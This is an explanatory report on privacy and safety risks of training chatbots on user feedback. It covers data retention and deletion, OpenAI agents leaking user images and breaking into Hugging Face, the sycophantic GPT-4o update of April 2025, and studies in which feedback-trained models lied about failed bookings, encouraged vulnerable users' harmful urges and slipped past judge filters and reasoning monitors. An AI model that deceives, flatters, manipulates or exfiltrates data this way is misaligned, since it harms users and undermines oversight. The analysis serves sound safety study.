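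OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, and trained it to label names, contact details, addresses, private dates, account numbers and passwords in text. It found about 98% of the personal details in a standard benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tackles a bad habit people have when interacting with AI*. If the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each detail, it will miss at least one in about 18% of conversations that contain ten. OpenAI also warns that the filter may miss uncommon identifiers. Even a filter that caught every such detail might not protect the software engineer with early-onset Parkinson's, whose message had no name or contact details to remove.

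Using a preference model still involves human review and can increase it, because annotators like Meta's may read real users' chats to compare replies. Learning from thumbs-ups instead could avoid this, but Google also sends feedback to specially trained reviewers. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, feedback is one of the few things that leads a human to review a response in Ask Photos, which answers questions about a person's pictures.

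Companies also need annotators to correct what user ratings get wrong. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, a fault that thumbs-ups can encourage. A company that relies less on user ratings because of this may have annotators read more of its users' chats.

The reporter's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication and later pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. OpenAI discloses on one help page that it may send parts of users' content to service providers for "data annotation". Many users may not realize this can mean that a person reads their conversation.

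In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. European law may therefore require a company to tell users about the contractors who receive their data, even if it hides usernames from those contractors.

### Fifty-three images and no memorization

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents had sent data out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The links weren't publicly listed, and OpenAI has worked with the hosts to remove most of the images. OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem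 Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

The posting, which OpenAI called "not an appropriate use of this data", came before the safeguards the company added after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI initially treated that break-in as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

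The leaked images were uploaded files, so the agents could leak them without having memorized anything. Testing what a model's weights can reproduce would not reveal the risk of a leak like this, or of the theft of stored sessions from Cursor. An agent or intruder who can open a file gets an exact copy, even if the trained model would never reproduce any of it.

An agent that practices on a real user's request receives that user's text and images, and can send them elsewhere if it has internet access. That may be how these agents got the images, which came from users who hadn't opted out of training. A company that uses a preference model can avoid this by taking practice prompts from staff or public datasets and keeping the rated chats on a separate system, but it still has to enforce that separation.

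*OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI removes account details before training and can't link the leaked images back to accounts. This protects users from anyone who sees an image but doesn't recognize what's in it. But it means OpenAI presumably can't notify the people affected, or find their other images in the training data if they ask for deletion.

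### Deleting the boiler letter

Suppose the user gives the boiler letter a thumbs-up in March and asks the company to delete the chat in September. Turning off training wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the setting applies only to new conversations and doesn't delete saved chats.

Deleting the chat from the user's history may not remove every copy either. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation for future training. It also separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects the user's privacy when employees see the chat but makes the copy harder to find later. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* warns that deletion rights are "limited" and that acting on requests about training data can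 be complex.

Even if the company erases every copy of the letter, the models it has already trained stay the same. To remove the letter's effect completely, the company would have to retrain them without it.

| How the company used the chat | What it would have to retrain |
|---|---|
| Trained the chatbot on the letter | The chatbot, starting from the last version before the letter |
| Trained a preference model on the chat, then tuned the chatbot on its scores | The preference model, then the chatbot |
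| Did the same and reused the request as a practice prompt | Both models, leaving the request out of tuning as well |
| Trained a preference model and used it only to choose between replies | The preference model |

Retraining a chatbot to remove one person's data is rarely practical. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a session from six months ago could have influenced nearly 900 later versions. At Meta, tuning a chatbot with P[Love] took roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours, and the company would have to retrain P[Love] before repeating that work. Cho and Sun's method makes deletion far easier, because their preference model has only 2,049 trained weights and the language model never changes.

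Erasing a chat doesn't undo its effect on a preference model that has already learned from it. Suppose the model has learned from four ratings of letters that mention a relative's illness. Three were positive, including the one for the boiler letter, so it predicts a 75% chance of a thumbs-up, or a score of log 3 (1.10). The score stays at 1.10 after the chat is erased. Without the boiler letter in the training data, two of the three ratings would be positive, and the score would be log 2 (0.69).

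The company then tunes a base model that mentions the illness in half its letters. If letters without it score 0 and $\eta = 1$, the tuned model mentions the illness in

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{1.10}}{0.5\,e^{1.10} + 0.5} = 75\%$$

of its letters, compared with 67% if the user had never rated the chat. Deleting the record changes neither the score nor the 75%. With 100,000 ratings the difference would be tiny, but deletion still wouldn't remove it. It could also spread, because people will rate the tuned model's letters and the company may train its next preference model on those ratings.

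Exact deletion is therefore harder when a company tunes a chatbot through a preference model, because it must retrain two models instead of one. But failing to retrain does less harm. A chatbot that has become slightly more likely to mention illness reveals nothing about this family, whereas one trained directly on the letter might reproduce the address. The preference model itself is more sensitive than the chatbot tuned with it, unless the company trained the preference model with differential privacy.

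A reasonable compromise would be to remove the chat from the training set immediately and retrain the preference model on a regular schedule, which companies have to do anyway as preferences change. The chatbot would lose the letter's influence at its next tuning, provided the company restarted from the base model and used no data from the old version.

### Shorter storage would help more

Using a preference model mainly protects against a user's recorded text leaking to other people through the chatbot's weights, and that protection is incomplete if the company reuses users' prompts. It doesn't stop a contractor from reading a chat, an agent from posting an image or a thief from copying a database. Those risks depend on how many chats the company keeps, how long it keeps them, and who or what can open them.

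Storage and human review also affect people who never used the chatbot. The boiler letter mentions the landlord and the sick child, neither of whom clicked anything or had a setting to turn off. Removing the user's account details doesn't protect the landlord or the child if their names stay in the text.

Storing rated chats for less time would reduce all of these risks. If ratings arrived at a steady rate, a company that deleted rated chats after three months would hold a twentieth as many as one that kept them for five years. It would lose some rare examples, but old preference data becomes less valuable anyway, as Meta found with its social chatbots.

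The largest companies would still have plenty of data. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each user got one reply a week and rated it as rarely as Meta's users give hearts, OpenAI would receive about 900,000 ratings a week, nine times as many as Meta used to train P[Love]. Small companies have a better reason to keep ratings for years. The 372 Google developers who together rated about 200 replies in nine weeks would, at that rate, produce fewer than 6,000 ratings in five years.

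## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on user feedback can make a chatbot worse even when users have given permission and none of their feedback leaks. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a new training score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It had passed a live test because the users who tried it liked it.

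### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model praised people extravagantly, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told by ChatGPT that it "has potential".

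Late on Sunday night, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This was quick because it didn't change the model's weights, but it couldn't undo what the model had learned in training. On Monday, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March update. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

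### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI tunes its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

OpenAI says the thumbs signal it added in April is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favor agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though it called this an early assessment. The other changes it named were fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier chats. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

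OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that feedback caused.

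The April update can't have caused all of GPT-4o's sycophancy, since the March version was already sycophantic. Earlier user feedback may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, and that ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked the model. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

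OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned ratings of old replies into scores for new ones. We can reasonably infer that it trained a preference model, because scoring unrated replies normally requires one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reaches the same conclusion and notes that such a model would have to learn from single ratings, as Meta's P[Love] does. OpenAI could instead have collected fresh ratings throughout training, as Cursor does, but it doesn't mention doing so.

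Training directly on the chats that users liked would probably not have prevented the problem, because the bias comes from the ratings. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. This is always the case with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Someone who has shared a poem wants to hear that it is good, whereas a paid annotator reading the exchange has no such stake.

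### How a third reward can change the winner

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the person with the cereal cafe idea is serious. A candid reply explains why the cafe would probably lose money, and a flattering reply calls the idea brilliant. Three reward signals each score both replies from 0 to 1.

| Reward signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
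| Primary | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Thumbs | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on safety, the candid reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. Now the company gives thumbs a weight of 30% and shrinks the other two in proportion, to 56% and 14%. The totals become

$$\text{candid: } 0.56(0.8) + 0.14(0.9) + 0.3(0.4) = 0.694$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.56(0.6) + 0.14(0.9) + 0.3(0.9) = 0.732$$

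The flattering reply now scores higher overall, although both original signals score each reply the same as before. The ranking reverses once the weight on thumbs exceeds about 24%.

Flattering replies can become more common well before that point. Suppose the base model writes each of the two replies half the time, and the company tunes it with a KL penalty at $\eta = 20$. The last column gives the shares from the exact solution for the tuned model.

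| Training setup | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattering share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thumbs signal | 0.820 | 0.660 | 4% |
| Thumbs at 20% | 0.736 | 0.708 | 36% |
| Thumbs at 30% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 68% |
| No thumbs signal, memory added | 0.820 | 0.740 | 17% |
| Thumbs at 20%, memory added | 0.736 | 0.772 | 67% |

With a 20% weight on thumbs, the candid reply still scores higher, but the flattering one is nine times as common as before. In the last two rows, memory lets the chatbot tailor its praise to the user's life, which raises the flattering reply's primary score from 0.6 to 0.7. Memory and a 20% weight on thumbs together put the flattering reply ahead, though neither is enough alone. OpenAI suspected this kind of interaction when it said that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have tipped the balance in combination.

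A signal's weight can also understate its influence. When the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, it favors the flattering reply by 0.10, while the primary signal, with a weight of 64%, favors the candid reply by 0.13. The thumbs signal has nearly four-fifths of the primary signal's influence with less than a third of its weight, because its scores for the two replies are further apart. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to raise. Adding praise to almost any reply is easier for a model than being correct more often.

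### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so flattery such as praise for a bad business plan was outside their main focus. None of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

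OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

Only the staff who tried the model by hand noticed a problem. OpenAI says that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

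Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI believe the flattery was intentional. He thinks it was a training and evaluation error, and says that the people who shape model behavior at the leading companies aren't thinking about user retention. That may be true of the researchers, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the product team was already using daily and weekly return rates as an important measure. Since flattery can raise return rates, OpenAI could have chosen a flattering chatbot without wanting one, simply by picking the candidate with the best rates.

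### Testing approval with more approval

A sycophancy test would have helped, but the live test was also circular. If people give too many thumbs-ups to flattery, training on those ratings makes the chatbot more flattering, and the flattery then earns more thumbs-ups in the live test. Thumbs-ups can rise in the same way whether the replies have become more useful or merely more pleasing. Testing on more users would only make the company more certain that people liked the new version.

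At Meta, tuning on heart reactions also led live users to give hearts more often, but the loss was visible because separate helpfulness scores fell. OpenAI needed a similar measure that flattery couldn't improve. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but return rates may not be independent enough of flattery, since they also favored HH.

The public response was very different from the test result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update right away, though those users may not be typical. Another possible explanation is that people enjoy praise in a single chat but find it worthless once they see ChatGPT calling everyone else a genius too.

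More recent experiments suggest that live ratings can still steer a company towards a less accurate chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, three with different personas set in the system prompt and one with no persona. They randomly assigned about 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. In a separate benchmark, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

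| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other three |
| No persona | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Told to agree and validate at all costs | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version with no persona |

The fourth version was mildly sycophantic and got similar ratings. A company choosing by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version, and might not have noticed that another one abandoned nearly all its correct answers. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used, so the accurate version's low ratings don't seem to reflect worse help. However, the study had only about 50 people per version in each task, so it could have missed moderate differences, and the participants weren't asking the factual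 questions on which the versions differed most.

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often through sycophantic validation. An update that doubled that rate would affect fewer than one more conversation in a thousand and hardly change the average rating. The people harmed might not give a thumbs-down either, since most of those in the study who had acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret.

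### What OpenAI did next

In its fuller statement of May 2, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes deal more directly with the decision to overrule the testers than with the training that produced the flattery.

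OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. OpenAI was also improving its measures of long-term usefulness so that it would not rely only on whether people liked an answer in the moment. But it still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

For GPT-5, released that month, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

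This directly counteracts the bias in user ratings, but it could make the evaluation circular. OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured the improvement with the same method that scored sycophancy during training. If it did, the model could have learned forms of flattery that the method misses, and the results wouldn't show it. Some outside evidence supports the improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But on one of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, the later GPT-5.4-mini, with no persona, still agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% when told to put accuracy first.

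*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to limit the tuning itself so that the model doesn't agree with users' opinions more than it did before. Within that limit, the method produces the model closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary tuning would have produced. This would prevent new sycophancy but leave any that was already there, so applying it to GPT-4o's March version would have preserved that version's flattery.

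OpenAI still uses user feedback, including to train the router that GPT-5 launched with. The router picks which model answers each request, and its training draws partly on users' preferences and on when they switch models. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann takes this to mean boosting engagement even if that means more sycophancy, but it could also mean correcting for the bias in those signals.

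A later episode showed that a reward can affect a model's behavior beyond the setting where it is applied. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of replies but two-thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, yet the habit also grew in replies without it. Some of the models' own replies then became fine-tuning data, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

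To find the cause, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words and checked which reward signal scored the replies with those words higher. The Nerdy reward did in 76.2% of the datasets. A company could run the same check on a preference model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using pairs of replies that differ only in how much they flatter the user. If the more flattering replies consistently score higher, the company can lower the signal's weight or correct the training data.

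## Simulated users who can be manipulated

Misbehavior that a chatbot shows only to the few users who reward it would be much harder to catch than GPT-4o's flattery, which was easy to notice because so many people saw it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behavior by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. No real people took part, and the main model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, is now old. But none of the simulated users was trying to corrupt the chatbot, and later studies have tested parts of the result in other ways.

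### Four settings and their raters

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the simulated conversations.

| Setting | Opening situations | What earns a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful urge, such as gambling | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | 12,800 | Hiding that a booking has failed | Lie about it, or talk the user out of booking |
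| Advice on risky actions | 25,600 | Getting the user to go ahead | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

In three of the settings, a separate copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each. If it gave a 50% chance to a 6 and a 50% chance to an 8, the reward was 7. GPT-4o-mini did the rating for risky actions because Llama wasn't realistic enough there.

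Real users rate only a few replies, but simulated users were bad at following instructions to do the same. Williams and colleagues therefore treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model directly on these conversations with KTO, generated new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

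### What the model learned

The original model had been safety-trained and behaved well in almost all conversations, except some about risky actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In follow-up tests of therapy conversations, the share of harmful replies to vulnerable users reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. In one example, when a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medicine from work, the trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing.

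In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

The simulated users who asked about risky actions were undecided. Those who went ahead were told that it had been a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. In political conversations, the model already agreed with users a lot before training, and it agreed more afterwards.

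Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama. It could also spread between settings, as when a model trained only on risky actions consistently lied about bookings.

### Misbehaving with 2% of users

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore reran therapy talk with a mix of vulnerable users and others. The chatbot received notes about each user, much like those from ChatGPT's memory feature. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

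Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that encouraging a harmful urge raises the reward by 0.8 with the vulnerable 2% and lowers it by 0.5 with everyone else, compared with giving good advice. Encouraging everyone changes the average reward by

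$$0.02(0.8) + 0.98(-0.5) = -0.474$$

Encouraging only the vulnerable users changes it by

$$0.02(0.8) + 0.98(0) = +0.016$$

Targeting therefore works better than encouraging everyone or no one. The average gain is tiny, but it comes from large gains in a few conversations, which can supply many of the thumbs-ups used in training.

Encouragement can raise the expected reward even when it is uncertain whether a user is vulnerable. If the probability that the user is vulnerable is $q$, encouragement changes the expected reward by $0.8q - 0.5(1-q)$, which is positive once $q$ passes about 38%. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue about 31 times as common among them as among other users is enough to raise $q$ to that threshold.

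Williams and colleagues tested several kinds of clue, with half the users vulnerable:

- **Favorite color.** Vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users by color faster than it had learned from notes about gullibility, possibly because calling someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.
- **No notes, and similar first messages.** The model struggled to tell the groups apart when it wrote only one reply, but had no trouble over two turns.
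- **Identical openings.** Only the user's reactions during the conversation could reveal anything. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

The 20% error rate makes sense in this mixture, because a user the model knows nothing about has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, above the 38% threshold in the example. If only 2% of users were vulnerable and the clues were weak, training would favor good behavior towards everyone. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on the mixture. The 2% result therefore shows that targeting can happen when the clues are clear, but the clues in a real company's data may be weaker.

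### Safety data and judge models

Mixing publicly available safety data into every round of training did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The other defense was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cutoff at 2. They also tried treating the rejected conversations as thumbs-down feedback instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

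In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often missed. The judge could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The false claims might have been easier to catch, since users would eventually find out they had no ticket.

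In therapy talk and politics, the judge did remove most of the harmful examples, yet the trained model could still become consistently harmful. Williams and colleagues think it learned from the borderline cases that remained. Suppose a mildly encouraging reply scores 1.9 for harm and a neutral one scores 1. Both fall below the filter's cutoff of 2, but vulnerable users prefer the first, so training pushes the model towards encouragement, possibly past the cutoff.

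If the company discards replies above the cutoff, the model isn't penalized for writing them. Cursor's Composer exploited a similar gap with its broken tool calls. Counting rejected replies as thumbs-downs penalizes them, but only for harm that the judge detects.

A judge can also encourage the wrong behavior if a company uses its scores as rewards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge's scores. Some scoring instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, while others played them down. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing these values had raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem. When they chose values at random, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

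### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong answer. Scores often barely differed from the original model's, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, there was no difference.

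The test questions contained none of the clues that set off the harmful behavior, so they measured how the model treats users who don't give those clues. Adding safety data made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores without fixing the behavior in therapy conversations. A company could wrongly believe its model was safe when the added data had mainly taught the model to do well on tests.

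A better test would be to ask the same question with different notes about the user. Williams and colleagues did this with a model trained on users of whom 10% were vulnerable. In their example, a man asked whether to take a little methamphetamine to stay awake at work. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but planned to explain the dangers of relapse when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

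The reasoning the model wrote before answering wasn't a reliable warning either. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user and rarely gave an openly harmful motive, so a monitor that looked for bad intentions would have missed most of this advice.

Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behavior change. Such tests can still miss targeting if they don't include the users being targeted. Other work still doesn't measure the risk. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains AI agents with simulated users, acknowledges that its measures don't cover users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

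### Would a preference model block the pattern?

Williams and colleagues argue that manipulation comes from flawed feedback, so they expect it with any training method. Their evidence covers only methods that train the model directly on conversations. Besides KTO, they tried fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations alone, which gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. They didn't train a preference model on the ratings.

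The simulated rater already worked much like a preference model, though, because it read the conversation and scored each new reply. A preference model that perfectly predicted those ratings would supply the same rewards, so the model tuned on them would have the same incentive to target vulnerable users. A preference model can help only if its scores differ from the users' ratings in a way that reduces that incentive.

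The earlier example can show three possibilities. Suppose the base model encourages a harmful urge 1% of the time, good advice scores 0, and the company tunes the model with a KL penalty at $\eta = 10$. The exact solution for the tuned model gives these rates of harmful encouragement:

| Preference model | With the vulnerable 2% | With everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the notes about the user | 97% | 0.007% |
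| Can't tell the two groups apart | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| Sees the notes, but a safety model subtracts 1 point for harm | 0.14% | Almost 0% |

In the second row, the preference model can learn only the average reaction, −0.474. The tuned model may still see the notes, but it gains nothing by acting on them. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on targeted manipulation. It would be hard to achieve because removing the notes isn't enough. A user's own messages can reveal the same information, and a preference model needs those messages to judge a reply's quality.

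Hiding the clues also works only when most users dislike the harmful reply. In the booking setting, no user could see that the booking had failed, so even the average rating rewarded lying about it.

The third row resembles Meta's use of a separate safety model alongside P[Love]. This approach works only if the safety model detects the harm, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to do when a chatbot was steering people away from booking. Meta measured overall safety but did not measure whether the chatbot treated a small group of users differently.

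### Auditing the scores

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests public preference models for a bias towards agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

This check predicted the effect of best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

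An audit that reported only the average score could still miss targeting. In the example, encouragement looks safe because it scores −0.474 on average, but it scores +0.8 with vulnerable users. To detect targeting, the audit would have to vary the clues about the user while keeping the question the same. The favorite-color result suggests that engineers might not think of the right clue.

In real preference data, people favor agreement only slightly overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more validating of two replies more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's public comparisons, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a dataset covering five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

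However, the preference for validation was stronger when users signaled that they didn't want to be contradicted. A preference model could learn to use that clue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and rebalancing the data by type of claim and by how open the user is to disagreement, but they didn't test whether this prevents targeted manipulation.

Information about a user can make a model agree with them more, even without the kind of training Williams and colleagues used. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that past conversations increased how much models mirrored a user's political perspective only when those conversations accurately revealed the user's views.

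### The two routes on the same ratings

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two routes more directly. Its chatbot advised simulated customers who couldn't see the features of three products. A larger Llama model played the customers and chose between pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training. The team tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 once with a preference model and PPO, and once directly with DPO.

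They measured how useful the advice really was. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met the customer's needs. The table also gives customers' satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When customers gave feedback | Preference model and PPO: satisfaction | Preference model and PPO: usefulness | DPO: satisfaction | DPO: usefulness |
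|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, training through a preference model harmed customers more than DPO did. Its score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, compared with at least 51% under DPO. Both chatbots got nearly perfect ratings because they falsely claimed that products had certain features.

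PPO may do worse because the chatbot keeps writing new replies and learning which ones score well, while DPO learns only from recorded replies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning with a preference model could produce much more deception than DPO when the training labels missed many lies. Williams and colleagues' repeated KTO falls between PPO and DPO because it trains without a preference model, as DPO does, but collects new replies in every round.

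Direct training has risks of its own, even when the feedback is well-meant. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own replies to 20 harmful requests, using a setup similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method of learning from follow-up messages. The model had refused or safely answered every request, and the simulated users praised it for doing so. Yet its compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%, and to 64% in a variant of the method.

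Flawed ratings can't explain that result, so both the feedback and the training method can matter. A preference model trained to predict the praise would presumably have scored refusals highly, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test one.

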